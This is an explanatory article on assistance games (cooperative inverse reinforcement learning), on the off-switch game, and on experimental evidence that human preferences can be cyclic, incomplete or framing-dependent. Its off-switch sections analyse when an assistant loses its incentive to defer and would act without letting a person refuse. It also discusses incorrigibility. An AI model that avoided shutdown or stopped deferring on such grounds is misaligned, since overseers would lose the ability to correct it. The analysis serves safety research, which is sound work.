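# Assistance games when human preferences are intransitive, incomplete or framing-dependent

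## How an assistance game works and what it assumes about the person

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI system, the assistant, working on the same task. Both aim to achieve what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is, so the assistant has to infer it from what the person does. Researchers in AI safety study these games as an alternative to the usual way of building AI systems, in which a designer writes down an objective and the machine maximises it even if it contains mistakes. The assistant in an assistance game instead starts with a range of candidate objectives and some confidence in each, which gives it a reason to observe the person, ask questions and accept correction.

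The model represents what the person wants with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, higher for outcomes the person likes better. Real people's choices may not fit any such function. A person may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, may leave some options unranked, or may choose differently when a question is reworded.

### The players, the reward and θ

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the standard definition. (Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour.) A game consists of

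- a set of world states, and a rule giving the probability of the next state from the current one and both players' actions;
- a set of actions for each player;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, one of which, θ, holds throughout the game and is visible only to the person;
- a reward function that turns the state, the two actions and θ into a number, which both players receive;
- a starting probability distribution over states and reward parameters, which both players know;
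- a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count.

In each round the players see the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. Because they share the reward, the person gains by teaching and the assistant gains by learning, so nobody has to program either as a goal. The assistant learns what the person wants without coming to want it for itself. For example, if it learns that the person wants coffee in the morning, it makes the person coffee. Later papers mostly treat "assistance game" and "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning" (CIRL) as synonyms, though Dylan Hadfield-Menell, on the podcast AXRP, called CIRL the simplest base case of a wider class.

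Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in the 2016 paper that an optimal pair of strategies exists in which behaviour depends only on the current state and the assistant's current probability distribution over θ. The assistant can discard the rest of the history, so all it retains about the person's wants is the weights it puts on members of Θ. This matters for inconsistent preferences because the assistant has no other way to record a pattern of choice that matches no member.

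In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The person makes two items, then the assistant makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Since the assistant learns nothing further, its best choice depends only on its average estimate of θ. It should make only paperclips if that average is above 5/9, only staples if it is below 4/9, and 50 of each otherwise. If the assistant starts with all values of θ equally likely and assumes the person acts as if alone, it infers from two paperclips that θ is above one half. Its average estimate rises to 3/4, so it makes 90 paperclips.

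This result is poor for a person whose θ is 0.52, because it is worth 46.8 to her and 50 of each would have been worth 50. She does better to make one paperclip and one staple. Her own two items are then worth 0.04 less, but the assistant infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each. By the same arithmetic, a mixed pair is better for any θ between about 0.45 and 0.55. A person's choice in an assistance game is therefore partly a way to inform the assistant, and what the assistant infers from it depends on how it expects her to choose.

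### How choices become evidence

People make mistakes, and a learner that assumed perfect choices would have to rule out a candidate θ after a single slip. Most work therefore uses the Boltzmann choice model, in which better options are more likely but not certain. For an action a, and with the sum running over every available action b,

P(a | θ) = exp(β·U(a; θ)) / Σ exp(β·U(b; θ)).

U(a; θ) is the utility of action a if θ is the true parameter. In games with multiple rounds, it includes the expected value of what follows. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes how choices approach pure chance as β goes to zero and settle on the best actions as β grows without limit. When the person chooses between options i and j, the log-odds of choosing i are β times the utility of i minus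 that of j, so errors become rarer as the difference in utility grows.

Bayes' rule then turns each choice into evidence:

P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ)·P(θ).

In the office supplies example, suppose the assistant considers only two values, θ = 0.8 and θ = 0.2, and treats them as equally likely. Two paperclips are worth 1.6 under the higher value and 0.4 under the lower. With β = 1, seeing the person make two paperclips multiplies the odds of θ = 0.8 by about 3.3, which raises its probability from 50% to 77%. A second identical choice raises it to 92%. With β = 5, a single choice raises it to 99.8%. The assistant's confidence therefore depends on how reliable it assumes the person is, as well as on what she did.

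Under this rule, no choice can count as evidence against Θ as a whole, because the probabilities over Θ add up to one before and after every observation. A choice can only shift probability from one candidate to another.

Choices can leave θ undetermined even when it exists. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac set up a block-building task with two possible target shapes. At a certain point, placing a block to the side is the only good move for the first shape and one of two equally good moves for the second. If the assistant gives the first shape probability b before this move, seeing it raises that probability to at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational the assistant takes the person to be. If b is below one third, the probability stays below one half. The assistant then completes the second shape whatever the person does, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call short-term incorrigibility. Their remedy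 is an assistant that interprets moves as deliberate signals. They prove that in a certain class of games one such move is enough to identify the person's true goal, θ*, so the proof assumes that a true goal exists.

### When a utility function exists

The existence of θ rests on an old result about preferences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out. Write "A ≽ B" for "the person finds A at least as good as B". The relation is complete if, for any two options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both, which is indifference). It is transitive if A ≽ B and B ≽ C together imply A ≽ C. On a finite set of options, a utility function u with

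u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B

exists if and only if the relation is complete and transitive.

To prove this, first suppose such a function exists. The relation is then complete and transitive because the ordering of numbers is. Conversely, suppose the relation is complete and transitive, and let u(A) be the number of options that A is at least as good as, counting A itself. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as every option that B is at least as good as, so u(A) ≥ u(B). If the person strictly prefers A to B, u(A) is strictly larger, because it also counts A and u(B) does not. By completeness, every pair has A ≽ B or B ≽ A, so these cases cover all pairs.

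A utility function u can represent a person's preferences only if they are transitive and complete. If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, u would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible. If a person neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them, no pair of utilities can represent that, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

But an assistant sees choices and can't observe preferences directly. Dean's microeconomics lecture notes, *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*, give the corresponding result for choices from menus. A person's choices from every possible menu drawn from a finite set of options maximise some utility function exactly when they meet two conditions. First, if she would choose an option from a large menu, she must also be willing to choose it from any smaller menu that contains it. Second,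 if she would choose either of two options from a menu, and would still choose one of them after more options are added, she must still be willing to choose the other too. A diner who orders steak tartare from a menu of steak tartare, chicken and frogs' legs, but chicken when the frogs' legs are removed, breaks the first condition.

Dean also points out the premise that choice depends only on which options are on offer, not on the order in which they are presented, the person's reference point or the time she has to think. In an assistance game, this means that an option's utility must not vary with its frame or with the rest of the menu. The Boltzmann formula makes the same assumption. Other options enter only through the denominator, which cancels in the ratio of two actions' probabilities, so adding a third option cannot change the odds between the first two.

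The assistant maximises expected utility, which requires more than completeness and transitivity. Those two principles fix only the order of the outcomes, so any numbers that keep the order represent the preferences equally well. But changing the numbers can change which gamble has the higher average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an even gamble between utilities 2 and 4, which averages 3, with an even gamble between 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. Replacing the 5 with 10 keeps the order of the outcomes but raises the second gamble's average to 5, above the first's. Maximising expected utility therefore makes sense only if the distances between utilities are meaningful. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern obtained such distances in 1944 by imposing further principles on preferences over lotteries, so using θ assumes that the person's preferences satisfy those principles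 as well.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, the same research group (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the model to a problem of control. A machine with a fixed objective has an incentive to prevent anyone from switching it off, since it cannot reach its objective once it is off. The paper examines whether uncertainty about the objective removes that incentive. Its key stated assumption is that one can describe the person as "acting, at least probabilistically, in accordance with a utility function".

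The game has one step. The assistant is considering an action whose utility to the person is U. The person knows U, but the assistant has only a probability distribution over it. The assistant can act at once, switch itself off (which has utility zero), or defer by proposing the action and abiding by the person's answer.

| Assistant's move | If the person approves | If the person refuses |
|---|---|---|
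| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and abide by the answer | U | 0 |

Let π(U) be the chance that the person approves an action of utility U. Deferring then has expected utility E[π(U)U], while the better of the other two moves has max(E[U], 0). The difference is the deference incentive:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

Theorem 1 covers a rational person, who approves when U is zero or more and refuses when U is negative. For her, π(U)U is the larger of U and 0, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. Hence Δ ≥ 0, and deferring is never worse than acting or switching off. If the assistant gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative, then Δ > 0, because deferring prevents the action when U is negative and still allows it when U is positive.

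*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through a numerical example of this from a 2019 book by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote both papers. An assistant named Rob is considering whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob takes her utility from the hotel to be anywhere from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking outright is worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance that she refuses and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking outright, so Δ = 8. The incentive to ask shrinks as Rob grows more confident. With a range of −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking 40.5, so Δ = 0.5.

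The result depends on a link between Alice's answer and her utility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this by replacing her with a coin that approves with a fixed probability p, regardless of U. Deferring is then worth p·E[U], which cannot exceed max(E[U], 0), so the assistant gains nothing by leaving the off switch in place.

Corollary 1 takes the opposite extreme, an assistant certain of U. The incentive becomes

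Δ = π(U)U − max(U, 0).

For a positive U this equals −U(1 − π(U)), and for a negative U it equals π(U)U. Neither can be above zero, and each reaches zero only if the person is rational, meaning that she is sure to approve a good action and refuse a bad one. Even then, deferring only ties with the best alternative. An assistant that is certain of U and sees any chance that she will answer wrongly does better without asking. In some cases that seems right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch within the child's reach. But the formula requires only that the assistant be certain, so it applies equally when the assistant is certain of something false.

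### What noise does to deference

Between these extremes the answer depends on how uncertain the assistant is and how noisy the person. Suppose that the assistant's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C),

where π′ is the slope of the approval curve and C is the event that the person overrules what the assistant would have done unasked. This follows from a standard identity for normal variables, E[Uπ(U)] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)], once one subtracts max(μ, 0). The negative term is the loss to expect if the overruling were random. The other term is what the person's knowledge contributes, and it requires her to become more likely to approve, on average, as the action gets better for her. With Boltzmann noise the slope is βπ(U)(1 − π(U)), which is always positive, so everything turns on the sizes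 of the two terms.

In the hotel example, the same level of noise in Alice's answers can leave asking better or worse than booking, depending on the range of values Rob considers possible. Suppose Alice follows the Boltzmann model with β = 0.1, so that she wrongly approves a hotel worth −10 to her about 27% of the time. If Rob's range is −40 to 60, asking is still worth about 16.5, compared with 10 for booking. If his range is −10 to 90, asking is worth about 39.5, compared with 40 for booking, so Rob books without asking her.

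Neth considers a cruder kind of error, in which Alice gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability however much is at stake. An error rate of about 1.2% is enough to stop the assistant deferring in the confident case, compared with about 31% for the original range. So Theorem 1 holds for a perfectly rational person whatever the assistant believes, but if the person can make errors, whether the assistant defers depends on those beliefs.

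Designers cannot avoid this problem by making the assistant as unsure as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the assistant was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty than that strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less valuable to the person.

### θ in current work

Later research has relaxed many of the game's assumptions but kept θ. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the requirement that the person be rational and reduced the complexity of solving the games by an exponential factor, but the person still knows the parameters of a reward function. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, let the parameter change from round to round, but in each round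 it has one definite value, which the person observes. The whole sequence is fixed before play begins, so it cannot respond to what the assistant does. They prove that learning has fundamental limits if it can.

In *AssistanceZero*, the largest test so far of the approach with real users, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft. Here θ is the plan of the finished house, which gives a block type for each position in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. Only the person can see the plan. A correct block earns +1 and a wrong one −1. There are about 10^400 possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies. The best version of a standard reinforcement learning method built about 7% of the house. The AssistanceZero algorithm, which predicts the person's actions and the rewards separately and then uses both predictions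 to plan, built 27% and reduced the simulated person's building actions from 200 to 158. It also reduced the number of actions human players needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

This is good evidence that assistants can infer a very complicated θ from behaviour and take correction along the way. Laidlaw and colleagues count it as an advantage of assistance games that the assistant's performance depends on "the true latent reward function", but in Minecraft such a function exists because the game's rules define one. All 10^400 possible goals are complete and consistent, and adding more goals of the same kind would not include one that ranks A over B, B over C and C over A.

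Even if no θ reproduces the person's choices, the assistant can still apply Bayes' rule and get a probability distribution over Θ. The questions are then what it will believe the person wants, and whether Δ, which it computes from that distribution, will stay positive, so that the person can still refuse.

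## Evidence that human choices do not fit one utility function

Psychologists and economists have run experiments since the 1950s to test whether people's choices satisfy the assumptions behind utility functions. Some experiments test for preference cycles, which violate transitivity. Others test for pairs of options that people cannot rank, which would violate completeness. Still others test whether choices change with the wording of a question or the other options on offer, neither of which should affect an option's utility. The evidence is much stronger for some of these violations than for others.

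### Tversky's gambles

People often answer the same question differently on different occasions, so one cycle in someone's answers proves little. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, therefore defined preference by majority: a person prefers x to y if she chooses x over y more than half the time. Write P(x, y) for the probability that she chooses x over y. Transitivity then becomes a condition called weak stochastic transitivity:

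if P(x, y) ≥ ½ and P(y, z) ≥ ½, then P(x, z) ≥ ½.

Anyone who follows the Boltzmann choice model satisfies it, because she picks the option with the higher utility more than half the time.

Tversky designed five gambles to produce intransitive choices. Gamble a paid $5.00 with probability 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less than the one before, with a probability 1/24 higher, ending with gamble e, which paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. Average winnings rose from $1.46 to $1.83. Participants saw the prizes as numbers but the probabilities only as shaded sectors of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the higher probability when comparing gambles far apart in the series.

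Tversky screened 18 Harvard students and invited back the eight who tended towards this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between every pair, with other gambles mixed in so that they would not remember earlier answers. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, and the violation was statistically significant for five by Tversky's test. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but e over a 85%. In the Boltzmann model the odds multiply along such a chain, so the first four rates would imply choosing a over e about 99.7% of the time, compared with the student's actual rate of 15%.

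Another participant said he chose by payoff when two gambles were close and by probability when they were far apart. He doubted that this could lead to intransitive choices. After Tversky explained transitivity, the participants were almost certain that their own preferences had been transitive.

A second experiment used hypothetical college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky screened 36 students, kept 15, and set the applicants' scores according to how large a difference each student seemed to ignore. About 31% of the triples of applicants produced cycles, compared with the 20% expected from the best-fitting choice probabilities that obey weak stochastic transitivity.

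Both experiments show that an experimenter can produce cycles, which was Tversky's stated aim, but not how common cycles are, since he selected both the people and the options. The spacing of the gambles also affected how many people showed the pattern. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 showed it with the original gambles, but only 6 did when he widened the gaps in probability and 8 when he narrowed the gaps in prize.

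### Telling noise from a true cycle

Random answers can also produce cycles. If a person compares three options in pairs and tosses a fair coin to answer each of the three questions, two of the eight equally likely results are cycles, so she appears to have cyclic preferences a quarter of the time without having any preferences. Repeating the questions helps, but if she chooses each option in a pair about half the time, most of her answers in a small sample can easily favor the option she chooses less often in the long run.

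When a person's preferences vary, their majority choices can form a cycle even if each of their rankings is transitive, and knowing the exact choice rates does not remove this problem. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the hypothetical example of a professor who meets a student three times a week at the alumni center, the library or the coffee shop. She always picks the nearer place, but she teaches in a different building each day, so her ranking changes. From best to worst, it is alumni center, library, coffee shop on one day, library, coffee shop, alumni center on another, and coffee shop, alumni center, library on the third. Over the week, she therefore prefers the alumni center to the library, the library to the coffee shop, and the coffee shop to the alumni center, each two thirds of the time.

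Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested a different hypothesis, that a person has some transitive ranking at every choice but not always the same one. This still limits the rates. Whenever she ranks x above y and y above z, she must rank x above z, and the first two happen together with probability at least P(x, y) + P(y, z) − 1. Hence

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

For the professor, the left side is ⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓ = 1, the highest value the inequality allows. Someone who chooses x over y and y over z 90% of the time, but x over z only 70% of the time, violates the inequality because the left side is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, even though her choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

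In Tversky's data, six of the eight participants' choice rates broke this inequality for at least one triple of gambles, but only one participant's violation was statistically significant. The student with the 99.7% prediction broke it for six triples, but with 20 repetitions per pair, the margins were small enough to be chance. Regenwetter and colleagues then ran the experiment on 18 unscreened students, using an updated version of Tversky's gambles and two new sets. One student violated the inequalities significantly, in two of the three sets. The test was reasonably sensitive, rejecting the mixture hypothesis about 77% of the time in simulations with 1,000 patterns that no mixture of rankings could produce.

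This weakens the case for true cycles, but it does not justify the assistance game's assumption that one θ holds throughout. No fixed θ reproduces the professor's choices if the assistant sees only which places she picks. If the assistant also knows where she is teaching, it can include her location in the state and find a utility function that fits, but not if her ranking shifts with her mood or with what she happens to notice.

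The result also depends on how preferences vary. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, pointed out that Regenwetter and colleagues assume a person draws a new ranking at each choice. He contrasted this with Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, which assumes a person keeps one ranking through a block of questions but makes random errors. If so, the combination of answers within a block carries information that is lost when only overall choice rates are used.

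Response times offer another way to separate noise from preference. People usually take longer over close decisions and make more errors on them, so a cycle due to noise should contain some slow choices. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, turned this into a test. Let Q(x, y, t) be the probability that a person choosing between x and y picks x within time t. They conclude that she prefers x if

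Q(x, y, t) ≥ Q(y, x, t) for every t, with strict inequality for some t.

For any time limit, she picks x within that limit at least as often as she picks y. They prove that if she preferred y, no noise that averages to zero could produce this pattern, provided that stronger preferences lead to faster choices.

The test was applied to two earlier lottery experiments, with 60 and 30 participants. It determined every preference in 21% of the possible cycles in one experiment and 54% in the other. Of those, an average of 19% and 14% per person, respectively, were true cycles by this test.

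That is the best evidence so far that noise does not explain every cycle, but it comes from a working paper, and the theorem concerns exact choice frequencies, which the experiments only estimate. For example, one participant's cycle includes a choice that the person made in 12 of 20 repetitions. Someone picking at random between the two options would make that choice at least 12 times about a quarter of the time.

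Cycles are easier to find with options designed to cause them. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, used lotteries based on a mathematical paradox. To illustrate the paradox, suppose three lotteries each pay one of three equally likely amounts: the first pays $2, $4 or $9; the second $1, $6 or $8; and the third $3, $5 or $7. The first pays more than the second with probability 5/9, the second more than the third with probability 5/9, and the third more than the first with probability 5/9. A person who always prefers the lottery more likely to pay more will have cyclic preferences. In Butler and Pogrebna's experiment, cycles were the most common pattern for some sets of lotteries. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, Birnbaum later argued that changing preferences combined with errors could also explain these data.

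The way an experiment displays the options also affects how often cycles occur. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) describes violations of transitivity as rare and disputed, but its three experiments, including a preregistered replication, found some violations using the kind of analysis that Regenwetter and colleagues recommend. Participants satisfied transitivity much more often when the display helped them assess each option as a whole. This fits Tversky's theory that cycles can arise when people compare options one attribute at a time, but not when they give each option its own value. The same person may therefore choose in cycles with one display and consistently with another.

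### Options that people may be unable to rank

Participants in both Tversky's study and the replication had to choose one gamble from every pair. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that this format imposes completeness on the data, because nobody can report indifference or the lack of a preference. A person who picks A half the time may be indifferent, unable to compare the options, changing her mind or making mistakes, so forced choices cannot show incomparability directly. Adding a "no preference" button does not fully solve the problem, because people may press it both when they are indifferent and when they cannot compare the options.

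Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to distinguish indifference from incomparability. Suppose a person is choosing between a career in law (A) and one in music (B), and prefers neither. She would prefer A⁺, the same law career with an extra $500 a year, to A. If she were indifferent between A and B, she should also prefer A⁺ to B, since she would regard A and B as equally good. If she still has no preference between A⁺ and B, she was not indifferent between A and B. Philosophers usually conclude that the two careers are incomparable for her, so her preferences are incomplete.

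The argument assumes that indifference is transitive. A person who overlooks small differences can treat A and B as equal, and A⁺ and B as equal, while still preferring A⁺ to A when the $500 is the only difference. She may also have a definite preference that she has not yet worked out. So the pattern rules out the ordinary utility representation, but it does not by itself show that her preferences are incomplete.

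Some experiments let people avoid choosing. In a 1992 study by Tversky and Eldar Shafir, participants imagined passing a shop with a one-day sale. When the shop offered a popular Sony CD player for $99, 34% said they would wait and learn more. When it also offered a better Aiwa player for $169, 46% said they would wait. If people chose by a fixed ranking, adding the Aiwa should not have made waiting more popular. The increase could reflect difficulty in comparing the two players or a reasonable suspicion that other good deals were available.

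Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl (2019) ran an experiment closer to the small-improvement test. Participants chose repeatedly between a lottery with known odds and one with unknown odds, or let a random device decide. Slightly raising the known odds improves that lottery, so someone with complete preferences should be indifferent at no more than one level of the odds. Many participants chose the random device at several levels. This could reflect incomplete preferences, but they may also have liked to randomise, perhaps as a hedge against the unknown odds.

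There is evidence that people like to randomise. Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva (2017) asked participants the same lottery questions several times in a row and told them the questions would be repeated. Most still changed their answers to some questions, which forgetting cannot explain. Some also paid a small fee to have a coin decide. Under expected utility theory, paying for the coin toss is always a mistake. If a person prefers one option, the toss gives her lower expected utility than choosing that option, and if she is indifferent, the toss is worth no more than either option, so the fee is wasted.

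Indifference could still explain much of the ordinary inconsistency in repeated choices, since an indifferent person loses nothing by varying her answer. A utility function can represent indifference, so not every unstable answer is evidence against one. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) set out to test whether indifference explains the inconsistency and whether people become more consistent with practice, using repeated menus without feedback.

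### Pricing, wording and the rest of the menu

Preferences can also depend on how an experimenter asks about them. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bets and choices in gambling decisions*, compared how people choose between two bets with how they price each one. For example, a 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $90 have the same average value. In pairs like this, people often choose the bet with the likelier prize but put a higher price on the bet with the larger prize. Their explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount to win and adjusting downwards, usually not far enough. People have no such starting point when they choose, so the size of the prize influences them less.

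One can describe the result as a cycle. Suppose a person prices the larger prize at $12 and the likelier one at $8, but chooses the likelier one. If her prices are accurate, she values the larger prize the same as $12, prefers $12 to $8, values $8 the same as the likelier prize, and prefers the likelier prize to the larger one. Alternatively, her choices and her prices may each be consistent but rank the prizes differently. In both cases, no single utility function fits all her answers.

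The economists David Grether and Charles Plott doubted that the effect mattered for economics. In 1979 they repeated the experiment with controls for the explanations an economist might offer, including weak incentives. Reversals remained common even when participants' earnings depended on their answers, so careless answering for no reward does not explain them.

Wording alone can have a similar effect. In 1981 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked participants to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first. Another group read that under the first programme 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance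 that 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the first, although the outcomes were the same.

The Many Labs project, led by Richard Klein, repeated this experiment in 2014 with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found the same effect at roughly half the original size. Each person saw only one version, so the experiment does not identify which individuals would have changed their answers. But random assignment makes the groups comparable, so the difference between them means at least some people must have been sensitive to the frame.

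The other options on offer can also affect what people choose, though this evidence is less consistent. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto (1982) studied pairs in which one product was cheaper and the other better. They added a decoy that was worse in every respect than one product but not the other. Few people chose the decoy, but the product that was better than it in every respect gained share. This attraction effect conflicts with the Boltzmann model, in which a new option cannot raise the share of an existing one.

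Later attempts to reproduce the decoy effect had mixed results. In 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that the effect appeared when numbers described the products but usually disappeared when participants saw pictures of the products or experienced them. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn failed to find it in most of their tests that year. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect requires people to notice that the decoy is worse and to have no strong prior preference. If they are right, the effect is real but occurs only under narrow conditions, and an assistant would encounter it mainly when showing people tables of numbers.

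### Data for training AI systems

Developers of language models collect human preferences on a large scale, typically by showing a rater two answers to a prompt and asking which is better. They then fit a Bradley–Terry model to the results. Researchers often state that such data contain cycles, but the support is mostly indirect. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) states that cyclic patterns are often present in human feedback, citing Tversky's experiments and a 2024 paper.

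*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a procedure for finding cycles and near ties before they dominate training. Its developers repeatedly train a model, compare it with human-verified answers, and correct or give less weight to labels that form cycles contradicting it. A dataset cleaned this way may contain fewer cycles than the raters produced.

Pooled data can contain a preference cycle even when no individual's preferences do. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example with three raters, whose rankings from best to worst are 3-1-2, 2-3-1 and 1-2-3. Two of the three prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. The cycle arises in the same way as in the example of the professor's three meeting places, with different people instead of different days. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*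 (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the probability of a majority cycle approaches one as the number of possible answers grows. This is a reason to expect cycles among groups of raters, but it does not show how often they occur in practice.

To find a cycle in one rater's preferences among options A, B and C, the same person must compare all three pairs. We can therefore learn little about any one rater's consistency from a dataset that spreads its pairs across many raters. Even a full set of three comparisons may be uninformative, as *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, illustrates. If B wins against both A and C, no result between A and C can complete a cycle.

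The clearest recent measurements of preference cycles come from AI judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested LLaMA3 models for cycles on two public datasets, varying the order of the answers to keep position bias from distorting the results. These rates can't be used as estimates for humans, since an AI judge may be inconsistent about answers that a person would rank easily, or the reverse.

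*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested language models' preferences against a stricter condition, strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses i over j and j over k, each at least half the time, it must choose i over k at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The Bradley–Terry model implies this because its score differences add up. Every combination of model and dataset violated this condition significantly, and no single ranking with independent random noise could explain the violations.

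### Which departures are well established

Framing effects and preference reversals are the best-established evidence that human choices do not fit one utility function. Both effects are large and have been replicated, and reversals persist when real money is at stake. Variation in repeated choices is equally well documented, but much of it fits a single utility function if treated as noise or indifference. This variation becomes a problem when the person's ranking changes for reasons the assistant cannot observe.

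The evidence for incomplete preferences is moderately strong. People delay, randomise and ignore small improvements in ways that an ordinary utility function does not allow, though each of these behaviours has other explanations. The attraction effect is reliable only in a narrow range of conditions. Stable preference cycles within one person are the most disputed departure from a single utility function, and probably the rarest outside experiments built to produce them. A group of raters can produce cycles even if each rater is consistent, but how often these cycles occur in human training data remains poorly measured.

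## What the assistant learns from preference cycles

Suppose an assistant is learning which of three restaurants, A, B and C, a person likes best. Offered two of them, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 80% of the time. The student in Tversky's experiment who chose in a cycle did so at similar rates. No utility function can represent a cycle, so the assistant's model is misspecified, meaning that no θ in Θ describes how her choices arise.

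In the 1960s, statisticians worked out how the posterior (the probability distribution that Bayes' rule gives) behaves as data accumulate when every candidate hypothesis is wrong.

### How Bayes' rule settles on a wrong parameter

The result depends on a measure of how badly a candidate's predictions fit. Suppose the person chooses A over B with probability p, and a candidate θ predicts q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is

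D(p‖q) = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The divergence is zero if q equals p and grows as q moves away from p in either direction. If p is 80%, a prediction of 62% has a divergence of 0.076 and a prediction of 50% has one of 0.193. When the assistant asks about several pairs, the divergence of θ, written D(θ), is the average over the pairs, weighted by how often the assistant asks about each.

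Now take two candidates, θ₁ and θ₂. Each choice multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it, so the logarithms add up:

ln(odds after n choices) = ln(odds at the start) + Σ ln[P(choice | θ₁) / P(choice | θ₂)].

By the law of large numbers, the average term in the sum approaches its expected value under the person's real choice rates. The expected value of ln P(choice | θ) equals a constant, which depends only on those rates and the mix of questions, minus D(θ). The constant cancels in the ratio, so for large n

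ln(odds after n choices) ≈ n·[D(θ₂) − D(θ₁)].

If θ₁ has the smaller divergence, the odds in its favour grow exponentially, whether or not θ₁ is true. The starting odds only multiply this by a fixed factor, so with enough data the assistant puts nearly all its probability on the best-fitting parameter, the one with the smallest divergence.

Berk studied this problem for Bayesian learners in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966). In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982), White analysed the more common method of choosing the parameter value that makes the data most probable. This estimate also converges to a well-defined limit, which may or may not be the true value of the quantity the researcher cares about.

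The posterior also narrows as it would if the model were right. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) proved in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that, under fairly general conditions, the posterior approaches a normal distribution that keeps narrowing around the best-fitting parameter. In the restaurant example, if the assistant asks about each pair equally often, the best-fitting parameter makes all three restaurants equally good, as the next part shows. If the assistant starts with no opinion about the scores, its estimate of the gap between A and B has a standard deviation of about 0.16 after 100 questions about each pair, and about 0.016 after 10,000. At that point, the assistant is 95% sure that the person's chance of choosing A over B is between roughly 49% and 51%, even though she has chosen A in about 8,000 of 10,000 cases.

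The width of the posterior also doesn't reliably measure how well the assistant has located the best-fitting parameter. Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of a learner that estimates an average while assuming the data have a variance of 1. If the true variance is much larger, the learner's 95% intervals are far too narrow and can almost always miss the average, while a much smaller variance makes them far too wide.

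*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows the same convergence on artificial data. It starts with choice probabilities that fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly, then alters them so that no Bradley–Terry model can fit but the best-fitting scores stay the same. As the samples grow from 128 to 32,768, the scores learned from both versions approach the same target. The error in the predicted choice probabilities remains larger for the altered version, because part of it comes from the model and more data cannot remove it.

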